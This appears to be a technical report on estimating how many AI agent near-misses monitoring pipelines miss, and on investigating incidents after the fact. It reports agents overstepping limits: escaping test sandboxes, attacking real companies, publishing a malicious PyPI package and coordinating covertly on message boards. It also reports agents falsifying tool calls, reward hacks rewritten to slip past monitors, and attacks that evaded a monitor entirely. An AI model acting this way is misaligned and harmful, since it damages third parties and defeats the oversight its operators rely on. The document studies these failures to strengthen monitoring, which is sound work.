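An audit sample is a set of runs that staff draw at random from those the monitor did not flag. In the invented organisation, the sensitive monitor flags 160 of the month's 200 near-misses. The other 40 are among about 990,000 unflagged runs, or about one in 25,000. Staff who read 1,000 unflagged runs a month would find a near-miss about once every two years.

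If the staff read 1,000 unflagged runs and find no near-misses, then by the rule of three there could still be almost 3,000 among all the unflagged runs. Suppose they want to show that there are no more than 80, twice the true number. That is a rate of about 0.008%, so they would have to read some 37,000 runs without finding a near-miss, which is three years' work. They would probably fail, because a sample of that size contains 1.5 near-misses on average and has only a 22% chance of containing none. If they found a single near-miss, they would need about 59,000 reads in total to support the same limit.

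It makes more sense to draw most of the sample from runs that scored just below the monitor's threshold. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs hold 25 of the 40 missed near-misses. Staff who read 800 of these runs will find one near-miss on average, compared with 0.03 if they read 800 drawn from all unflagged runs. If they find none, the upper limit for that group is 75. Sorting by stakes also helps. About 49,000 of the unflagged runs are high-stakes, and they hold 32 of the 40. If staff read about 2,300 of these and find none, the upper limit for this group is 64.

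This works only if the missed near-misses scored close to the threshold, and a monitor that relies on an agent's mistaken reasoning may give a dangerous run a very low score. In the example, the other 15 missed near-misses are spread over 970,000 lower-scoring runs. If staff read 200 of those runs and found no near-misses, the result would still be consistent with more than 14,000 among them. Staff should keep reading some low-scoring runs and report a separate upper limit on missed near-misses for each score group.

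Each near-miss found in the sample stands for many in the estimate, so a dispute over one case can change the estimate substantially. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a similar problem in measuring the recall of an automatic detector on agent transcripts. Two annotators judged 60 events without seeing the detector's labels, and the researchers weighted each group of events by its size. By one annotator's labels, the detector had missed ten events. In eight of those, the agent had only repeated an identical tool call, which the written definition excluded, and the other annotator had left out all eight. Once the researchers stopped counting these as misses, the detector's estimated recall against the first annotator was 83%. At the invented organisation, one near-miss found in 1,000 plain random reads would add 990 to the estimate, so a second person should check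 every find against the definition.

### Planting known cases

In a seeded test, staff put a made-up harmful transcript through the review process to see whether anyone catches it. Because they know which transcript it is, they can follow it through each stage. Suppose the organisation uses the sensitive monitor with the filter described earlier, which together flag about 1,120 runs a month. Staff read 800 of those and 200 unflagged runs. They plant 100 made-up transcripts among the month's runs and get the following results, which are invented for this example.

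| Stage | Planted transcripts left | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | – |
| Monitor flags the run | 80 | 80% |
| Filter keeps the flag | 60 | 75% |
| A person opens the run | 43 | 72% |
| That person escalates it | 39 | 91% |

The monitor's recall is 80%, but end-to-end recall is 39%. The largest losses are at the monitor, at the filter, and in the queue of flagged runs that nobody has time to open, so training the readers would help least.

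Staff can also use the result to estimate the total number of near-misses. If they confirm 78 real ones in that month's flagged runs, and the process catches real cases as often as planted ones, the estimated total is 78/0.39, or 200. Allowing for chance in both counts, the range is roughly 150 to 270.

Small tests give much wider ranges for the true rate than large ones. Anthropic's filter and summariser surfaced four of five hidden transcripts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. If 80 of 100 planted transcripts get through a stage, the range is about 71% to 87%.

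Planted transcripts also have to enter the system at the same point as real runs, because a test that begins at the monitor leaves out everything the monitor never receives. Anthropic samples some internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%. If each prompt is sampled independently, a run with 50 prompts would have about a 10% chance of being checked at all, and a monitor that caught 80% of what it read would catch at most 8% of such runs. Anthropic compares its gaps in coverage to a fixed reduction in recall, because it thinks its model is unlikely to exploit those gaps.

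Reviewers of flagged runs should know that planted cases exist, but not which cases are planted. Whoever planted them should be ready to step in before a reviewer acts on one as if it were real, for example by shutting down a server.

### When planted cases are unlike real ones

The estimate of 200 is reliable only to the extent that the planted near-misses resemble real ones. Tests that Anthropic reported in April 2026 show how much recall can vary. The results below come from one version of the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs.

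| What the testers gave the monitor | Caught |
|---|---|
| Made-up transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Transcripts from an internal attack exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 |
| Medium-effort attack strategies from a METR tester | 7.5 of 10 |
| The METR tester's best attack strategy | about 0% |

The seven internal transcripts of reckless behaviour are the closest to ordinary near-misses, and the monitor did worse on them than on the made-up ones. It caught five of the seven, but with so few transcripts, that result is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 29% to 96%. The figure for METR's best attack matters much less to a company counting accidents than to one worried about sabotage, since an agent clearing disk space isn't trying to get past the monitor.

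Another of Anthropic's monitors, which read only the agent's output and reasoning, caught 96% of one set of stealthy attacks but only 72% of a set of made-up reasoning about high-stakes actions. It sometimes missed cases in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Those cases closely resemble near-misses in which an agent stops itself. An organisation that plants only completed attacks will probably overestimate how many of these near-misses it catches.

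Real runs are also messier than planted ones because several things may go wrong at once. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted rule violations into valid agent transcripts and asked two AI models to find them. The first answer key was incomplete because an edit could create a genuine violation that the key didn't list. Even after the researchers corrected the key, recall fell sharply when a model could report another valid fault instead of the intended one. In trading tasks, recall of the intended violation fell from 93% to 30% for one model and from 78% to 32% for the other. A monitor might likewise report that an agent exaggerated its success but miss an attempted deletion in the same run.

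Past near-misses make good seeds once staff have changed the names and dates. But somebody already found them, so they are likely to be easier to catch than average. The set should also include cases that came to light by luck or through another team, and harmless real runs in which staff have altered a single step. The cases also need to be replaced regularly, because engineers will adjust the monitor until it catches the old ones. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score well without doing the task properly. When a model repeatedly rewrote the detected hacks using the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hostile, but it shows that a high score on known cases may not carry over to new ones.

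### GovAI's critique of published results

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge how well after-the-fact monitoring works at Anthropic and OpenAI. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its own monitoring of this kind. Both companies test their monitors with planted attacks. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how often the attacks get through the later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

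GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report the share of planted attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make planted attacks resemble plausible real ones, since otherwise the figures for review and escalation aren't informative.

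Anthropic has done some of this. It has published sampling rates for different kinds of traffic, and it tried to measure what gets through the filters in a small test with five transcripts, though the test didn't measure what a reviewer would decide. Anthropic also said it had not run an end-to-end test on transcripts written to evade its monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, it acknowledged in August 2026 that it still hadn't extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review.

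Companies should also report how many transcripts reviewers opened, a figure that matters for near-misses but is missing from the recommendations. In the invented test, the pipeline sends 60 planted transcripts to human review, but people have time to open only 43. A company could accurately report that 60 were sent and that reviewers escalated 91% of those they read, and readers could not tell from either figure that 17 were never opened.

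Detection time matters for accidents as well as attacks. A faulty scheduled job that runs 1,500 times a month will run about 350 more times if staff take a week to notice the fault.

Companies may object that detailed results would help a model or an attacker avoid detection. Anthropic says that its defences depend significantly on secrecy, and it keeps descriptions of specific weaknesses out of its public reports so that they don't end up in training data. That is a good reason to withhold the attack strategies, but a weaker one to withhold overall rates, which reveal much less about how to get past the monitor.

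### Comparing two sources

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and checking what share of a later catch carries marks. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two lists of near-misses. Suppose the monitors find 120 near-misses in a month, staff who work alongside the agents report 15, and 12 are on both lists. The monitors found 12 of the 15 that staff reported, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all near-misses, the total is

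120 × 15 / 12 = 150

The true total is 200, so the monitors' real recall is 60%. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a near-miss more likely to be on the other, but in practice both sources tend to catch the obvious cases. The table shows one way to get these numbers.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses in the month | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by monitors | 90 | 30 | 120 |
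| Reported by staff | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| On both lists, on average | 10.8 | 0.9 | about 12 |

Most staff reports are about obvious near-misses, which the monitors nearly always find. If staff had reported obvious and subtle near-misses equally often, about 9 cases would have been on both lists, and the formula would have given 200.

More data doesn't remove this error. With only 15 staff reports, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of about 125 to 231 for the total, which happens to include the true number. After a year of similar months, the range would narrow to roughly 145 to 170 and no longer include the true number. Estimating each kind of near-miss separately can help, but only if staff can tell the kinds apart, and in most months at most one subtle case would appear on both lists.

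The formula can also overestimate the total. If the monitors mainly cover coding agents and most reports come from customer-service staff, few cases will be on both lists, even if each source does well in its own area. Including unconfirmed flags also inflates the estimate. If the organisation entered all 1,120 flagged runs instead of the 120 real near-misses among them, the formula would give 1,400.

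OpenAI stated that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, which is an extreme case of overlap. If every staff report is also on the monitor's list, the formula gives a total equal to the monitor's own count, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. But suppose the invented organisation's staff reported 15 near-misses, all of them obvious. Monitors that find 90% of obvious cases but miss 40% of near-misses overall would have a 21% chance of finding all 15. GovAI's doubt about the OpenAI result is therefore justified, although a perfect match is still some evidence that the monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour employees notice.

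A better second source would rely on evidence that the monitor doesn't use. For example, staff could list every file restored from a backup in the past month, identify which ones an agent had deleted, and check how many of the runs responsible the monitor had flagged. That list would include mistakes that nobody reported, but not deletions that a permission check had blocked.

### Correcting the flag rate

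It is tempting to skip the reading and estimate the number of near-misses from the number of flags. If q is the share of runs that the monitor flags, r its recall, f its false-positive rate and p the true share of runs with a near-miss, then q = rp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator subtracts the flags that harmless runs would produce, then scales up the rest to account for missed cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it for AI judges.

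This correction works well when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for agents. An automatic classifier marked 26.1% of them as vulnerable. In a check on 200 skills, the classifier caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly marked 5.8% of the harmless ones. Correcting for these errors gave a rate of 26.5%, almost the same as the original.

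Near-misses are so rare that a small error in the false-positive rate, f, can change the estimate by more than the true number of near-misses. The sensitive monitor flags 10,158 of the organisation's 1,000,000 runs. With the exact values, a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula correctly gives 200 near-misses. If the staff had measured the false-positive rate as 0.95%, the formula would give about 830, and if they had measured it as 1.05%, about minus 430. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative, and therefore meaningless, whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate.

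The staff can't realistically measure the monitor's false-positive rate accurately enough to estimate the number of near-misses. Suppose they label 1,000 harmless runs and find that the monitor flagged 10. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the number of near-misses could be anywhere from zero to about 6,700. To know the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, they would need to label about 3.8 million harmless runs, nearly four times as many runs as the organisation's agents complete in a month. Even then, the estimate could still be off by up to about 130 near-misses in either direction.

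Published error ranges can be misleading even for events more common than near-misses. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tested versions of the correction on simulated surveys of past infection. In one set-up, the true rate was 1%, and the test had a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Only 59% of the ranges contained the true rate, when 95% should have. Near-misses in the invented organisation are fifty times rarer than those infections.

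The error rates also have to stay the same across all the runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation of its own correction, which applied error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. Suppose the invented monitor's false-positive rate doubled to 2% in the 5% of runs that are high-stakes, perhaps because a team had changed its deployment scripts. The estimate would rise from 200 to about 830 even though the number of near-misses had stayed the same.

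A monitor that flags nothing does not show that near-misses are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. On one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a zero rate from such a judge can't put any limit on the true rate without separate human data. When a weak judge does flag something, the paper illustrates multiplying the flag rate by three to six, but warns that this is only a rough guide because recall was measured over patterns of failure and the flag rate over turns in a conversation. An organisation should measure recall and the flag rate in the same unit, either per run or per action.

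To estimate the total number of near-misses when they are rare, staff should read the flagged runs, count the near-misses they confirm, and divide that count by the end-to-end recall from a seeded test. Because staff remove the false alarms, the estimate no longer depends on knowing the false-positive rate to a hundredth of a percentage point, but it still depends on how realistic the planted cases are.

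### Stating what remains unseen

Readers can easily mistake a count of confirmed cases for the rate at which a behaviour occurs. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview had been dishonest about certain reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in under 0.0002% of completions "according to our automated offline pipeline". Anthropic was right to name the pipeline, but readers can't work out how often the behaviour occurred without knowing what share of such cases the pipeline finds. The pipeline would be most likely to miss dishonesty that hides an action well.

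A truthful statement gives the number found, how people looked, the estimated total and the assumption behind it. It also names any runs that nobody could check, including runs without a transcript. If two methods disagree, it gives both results instead of averaging them. The invented organisation, which for simplicity has a transcript of every run, might write:

> Our agents completed 1,000,000 runs this month, and a monitor checked all of them. We read 800 of the 1,120 flagged runs and confirmed 78 near-misses. Our review process caught 39 of 100 planted cases. If real near-misses are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 200 in total (range 150 to 270), and we missed about 120. Comparing our monitor's finds with staff reports suggests a total of 150, but we think that is too low because both sources are more likely to include obvious cases. We also read 200 unflagged runs,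 half of them high-stakes, and found no near-misses. That sample is too small to rule out 1,500 more in high-stakes runs, or 28,000 elsewhere, of a kind our monitor does not detect.

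## Searching stored runs after an incident and learning from what turns up

The invented organisation failed to catch about 120 near-misses this month, which are still in its transcript store. Staff could search for them at any time, but companies tend to search old runs only after an incident, when they know what to look for. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in the summer of 2026, and in both cases the first selection of transcripts left out runs that mattered.

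### Anthropic's three searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that suspicious transcripts turned up on the first day and that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, in a search that covered 141,006 runs.

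Nobody had noticed these three incidents when they happened, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach hadn't detected anything either.

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, the model has to break into a made-up company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

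In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text on its assigned target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that company instead. Claude Mythos 5 read that staff at the made-up company regularly installed a software package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The test environment shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other machines for a replacement and broke into a real company's system.

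The PyPI case could have been much worse. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, so ordinary users had little time to install it.

The January incident was discovered only in August, in the batch of transcripts that the July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, it then got into an outside party's system, found a password there and used it to gain administrator access. It also read one person's personal information.

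Anthropic says it relied on AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The choice of runs was probably also a weakness, because the search covered tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments were sealed. Network logs would have been a safer starting point, and Anthropic acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

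After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July.

| Search | Runs covered | How Anthropic searched them | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | AI agents searched the transcripts | 3 |
| August | The batch that the July search missed | A further scan | 1 more |
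| Wider scan | About 481 million transcripts, including other tests, training tasks and sub-agents' logs | A scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged | The same 4, and nothing as severe |

The second stage of the wider scan covered 9.2 million transcripts, far too many for people to review. At one minute each, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work.

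The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring because it works like a small seeded test. But this result is consistent with a true recall as low as 40%, and the scan's designers already knew what those four incidents looked like. The result also covers only cases of similar or worse severity. The four don't include any run in which Claude reached the real internet, noticed and left, though such a run would be an excellent near-miss to study.

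Before searching, staff should write down which runs the search covers, what sign it looks for and what counts as a find. After the refused deletion, the invented organisation might search the past year's 12 million runs for any command to delete files outside the agent's working folder, whether or not a check blocked it. A find would be a command that destroyed data in use or would have done so. Before announcing a result, staff could test the search by taking 50 deletions from the database servers' logs and checking whether it returns the runs that made them. If it misses a whole team's runs, it has the same fault as Anthropic's first search.

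### OpenAI's review of its own logs

In late July, OpenAI said it was also reviewing "broader activity from our models" beyond the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters report carried by Calcalist. Reuters' sources described other containment failures, though one said these were limited and the agents probably hadn't left OpenAI's own network. In September, OpenAI was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways, according to SiliconANGLE.

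OpenAI's staff had already seen some of what the company found in its records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Two weeks after the alert, hundreds of agents were using a message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

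A search after an incident should therefore include alerts that staff have already closed. The June alert was correct, but staff misjudged what it meant. Someone who knows about the later attack can judge much better which old alerts mattered, but they should be careful not to blame the people on call for failing to foresee it.

The way a company files its cases also affects what a search will find. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after Reuters had reported it (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the events closely resembled the run-up to the Hugging Face attack. But according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident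 and the wiki case as another example of misbehaviour that it had already documented in its research. A search of only the security team's incident records would probably have missed the wiki case.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's own reconstruction of the attack. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. Separately, two METR staff and one Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, studying how the agents had behaved. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The AI analysis they used, which OpenAI provided free, was worth roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript.

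The investigators' first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had assembled about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To check the set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could match only three of those to an author in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

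For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search that returned every transcript from the relevant dates that mentioned the message board's location. The enlarged set covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The simple search worked better because an agent had to mention the board's location to use it, whereas it could help the attack without doing anything investigators expected of an intruder.

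The extra transcripts also changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified their own tool calls, which an earlier sweep for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its report would have left out one of the most important facts about the records it relied on.

The AI agents that did most of the reading made mistakes that people took some time to catch. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland label, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5% of the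 attacking agents, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Using a different model for the analysis would reduce that risk. METR still believes the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for it to answer. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it after the incident. They could therefore establish what the model's agents did and wrote, but couldn't test why. Fortune (2026) criticised the lack of access to the model and the loss of about 10% of the agents' logs. The Decoder reported that METR had asked, in an earlier proposal, for investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, interview staff, and search training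 data for similar events. Anthropic could run its own models, so its study of the four incidents is a better guide to investigating a single case.

### Rebuilding the events

An investigation starts with a numbered list of the agent's actions and the time of each. For the refused deletion, the list would contain the instruction, the directory listing, the deletion command, the refusal and the clearing of the log files. Next to each action, staff should note what the server recorded at that moment.

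In a long run, the list can show how much time there was to step in. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It reached the real internet at action 30 and had settled on the malicious package by action 69, but didn't publish it until around action 1,400. In between, it mostly tried to get an email address and a phone number. For more than 1,300 actions, a monitor or a person could have stopped the run before it did harm, so the run was a near-miss for most of its length.

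If the log has no times, staff can estimate them. METR looked for places where an agent had happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. The investigators checked the method against the exact times of 20 tool calls, which OpenAI supplied.

Even careful reconstructions contain errors. Shortly after publishing its September study, Anthropic corrected two facts. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. Recording the evidence for each entry in the list helps people check the entry later.

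The list should also include the agent's reasoning. One simple way to test that reasoning is to show each tool result, without the rest of the run, to a fresh copy of the same model. When Anthropic asked copies of Mythos 5 whether each result came from a real or a simulated system, they answered "real" for 79%. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the part of the run where it debated whether the system was real. Both models could recognise the evidence, so something about the run must have changed how they read it.

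### Re-running the agent from a chosen point

To find out whether an action was typical or a fluke, investigators can give the model the transcript up to just before that action and let it continue. They repeat this many times and count how often the model does the same thing. Another AI model can make up plausible tool results, so that no command reaches a real system.

Anthropic thinks the research model may have called off its attack by luck, based on an experiment like this. When the researchers re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

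Even with a figure this low, the model might eventually have stopped. If every further ten actions had carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same reasoning had kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Investigators can also change one piece of evidence at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. The table gives some of Anthropic's results for the three incidents it studied in depth.

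| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% |
| Research model | An invented company in place of the real one | Backed off in 0% |
| Research model | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real | Backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's site in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted on it in 67% |
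| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | Acted on it in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A message to the model forbidding access | Acted on it in 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as often as without them |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |

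The three models went wrong for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It had assumed it had permission, and it largely stopped when the transcript showed otherwise. The research model's behavior depended on whether it accepted that the target was real. Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. In re-runs from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, signs that the internet was real raised how often it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often.

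These experiments have weaknesses. The made-up tool results never quite match real ones. The model also starts each re-run with a record of its own earlier misconduct, which may encourage it to continue. AI graders judged what happened in most of the re-runs, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions of a transcript more than any single percentage.

The same method would work for the refused deletion, on a copy of the server. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff re-run the agent 100 times from just after it lists the directories, and it tries to delete the database in 60 runs. When they give the directory a neutral name, it tries in 20. When they restore the name but have the listing show that files in the directory changed that morning, it tries in 5. In that case, the name misled the agent, and showing it the recent changes, which the server already had on record, would usually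 have prevented the attempt.

### An explanation that did not last

In July, Anthropic blamed the first three incidents mainly on a faulty set-up. It also drew some hope from the research model, the newest of the three, because it was the only one to stop by itself once it recognised that its target was real. By September, the company had withdrawn its explanation, and re-runs had removed most of the support for that hope. When Anthropic put other models in the research model's place at the moment it stopped, Claude Opus 5, which is newer still, never backed off. Claude Mythos 5.1 backed off most often, about 14% of the time.

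Anthropic published the July account within a week of finding the incidents, and it was right to tell the affected organisations quickly. But a company can report events within days and say it has not yet established the cause.

### Finding a cause that someone can fix

Most incidents have several causes, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the harm. In Anthropic's tests, the internet connection was open, the prompts didn't say which systems were off limits, some targets had become impossible to reach, and the models were too willing to carry on.

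The broadest fix is usually the most valuable, because the next case will differ in its details. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have helped in a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic reports that the model took unauthorised actions in that case too.

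Anthropic searched its training data for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, where a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused this by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks with no proper solution. The model's surroundings really were simulated during training, so it may have learned to make the same assumption elsewhere. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't rewarding it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

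The company did find a decision that it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training of only one included tasks where the right response to an obstacle is to accept failure. Its tests showed little difference between the two, employees found the version trained without these tasks more usable, and the company released that version.

To check, Anthropic resumed training from a midway point with a larger set of such tasks. It then scored the models for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The model scored about 5.2 at the midpoint, the released version of Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks scored 2.8. Because both versions were trained from the same midpoint model, this is better evidence than a comparison between two unrelated models. However, it rests on a few artificial scenarios graded by an AI model.

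### Testing the fix

After making a change, staff can re-run the agent from the original point to see whether it still takes the dangerous action. Anthropic tried this after adding two things to the research model's instructions: a command for ending the task if a fault had made it impossible, and a promise that the model would not be penalised. When the researchers re-ran the model from the moment it discovered that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up but couldn't, so a working exit might have prevented two of the four incidents.

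In another, less encouraging test, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope shortly before a harmful action. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Instructions at the start of a run may lose their effect in the same way, so an organisation shouldn't rely on a sentence in the prompt to protect a database several hundred actions later.

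Passing a test at one point in one transcript is weak evidence that a fix works in general. Anthropic therefore also rebuilt the situation from scratch on a simulated internet, as an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or publishing a malicious package. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

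These rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because the AI model that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model being tested also wrote that the situation was somehow fake, correctly this time. Comparing models is more informative, but the result depends on which models are compared. The newer ones did much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.7, which took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs and had caused one of the real incidents. Anthropic therefore has good evidence that it moved away from an unusually bad model, but weaker evidence that it has solved the problem.

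A related test covered ordinary work, such as software engineering, with tasks that a model could not complete without getting around its sandbox's restrictions. Mythos 5 tried to get around them in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Opus 4.7 tried in 48%, so in this test Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on it as well as on Mythos 5. Testing the same weakness in different settings shows how widely a fix works, and the results of these two tests differed noticeably.

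For the refused deletion, the invented organisation might change its tools so that every directory listing shows when the files last changed. Suppose staff then re-run the agent 100 times from the original point and it never tries to delete the database. By the rule of three, it could still try in up to 3% of runs. That may be acceptable for a task requested once a year, but a scheduled job that runs 1,500 times a month could produce up to 45 attempts a month. To show that the job would produce no more than about three a month, staff would need 1,500 re-runs without a single attempt.

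Staff should also test the new listing on servers where other kinds of data are in use, and on ordinary requests to free disk space. An agent that no longer deletes anything would pass every safety test, but employees would soon look for a way around it. Anthropic saw weak signs of a similar problem with Mythos 5, where training the model to accept failure seemed to also make it lazier. Its later experiments suggest that the extra tasks were not a particular cause.

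Some of Anthropic's fixes are simple enough for any organisation that tests agents to adopt. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because the models had been told that there was no internet access, which was false and may have led them to doubt what they saw. It has added the impossible exercise to its pre-release tests, so a future model that would repeat the July incidents should have a chance to do so on a simulated internet first.

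## Reporting near-misses inside and outside the organisation

When the invented organisation adds the date of the last change to every directory listing, its own servers become safer, but another company's agent may still trust a misleading directory name. People elsewhere can guard against the same mistake only if somebody tells them about it.

### Who reports, and to whom

Anyone who works with an agent should be able to report a near-miss, including contractors and people who only saw the result. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and noted that one group often sends most of the reports while other groups supply what is missing. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also submitted. The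 FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. A company that uses agents probably needs only one form and one address, but it should invite reports from just as wide a range of people.

Reports should go to a small team that can open transcripts and get settings changed. They shouldn't go first to the reporter's manager, who may have approved the agent's permissions. The team should tell the reporter what it found and what it changed, because people who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

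People who report near-misses also need protection. In the database case, the engineer gave a vague instruction to an agent on a production server. If a colleague reports something similar and is reprimanded, the next person will keep quiet. The organisation can promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a mistake they report, unless they meant to cause harm or hid evidence. Confidential reports, where only the team knows the reporter's name, are usually more useful than anonymous ones, because the team often has to ask what an instruction meant. An anonymous route is still worth having for anyone who doesn't trust the team.

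According to Wei and Heim, a reporting system can aim to learn from events or to hold someone responsible for them, but few systems do both, because people who expect a penalty don't volunteer information. The same problem can arise inside a company if managers rank teams by their number of near-misses, because teams will then report fewer whether or not the agents become safer.

The engineer never learned of the refusal, so could not report it. The permission check could show the user a short notice whenever it blocks a high-stakes action, with a report form that already contains the run's identifier. In the invented organisation, users would see about 4,000 mistaken notices a month, compared with 80,000 if the check showed one for every block.

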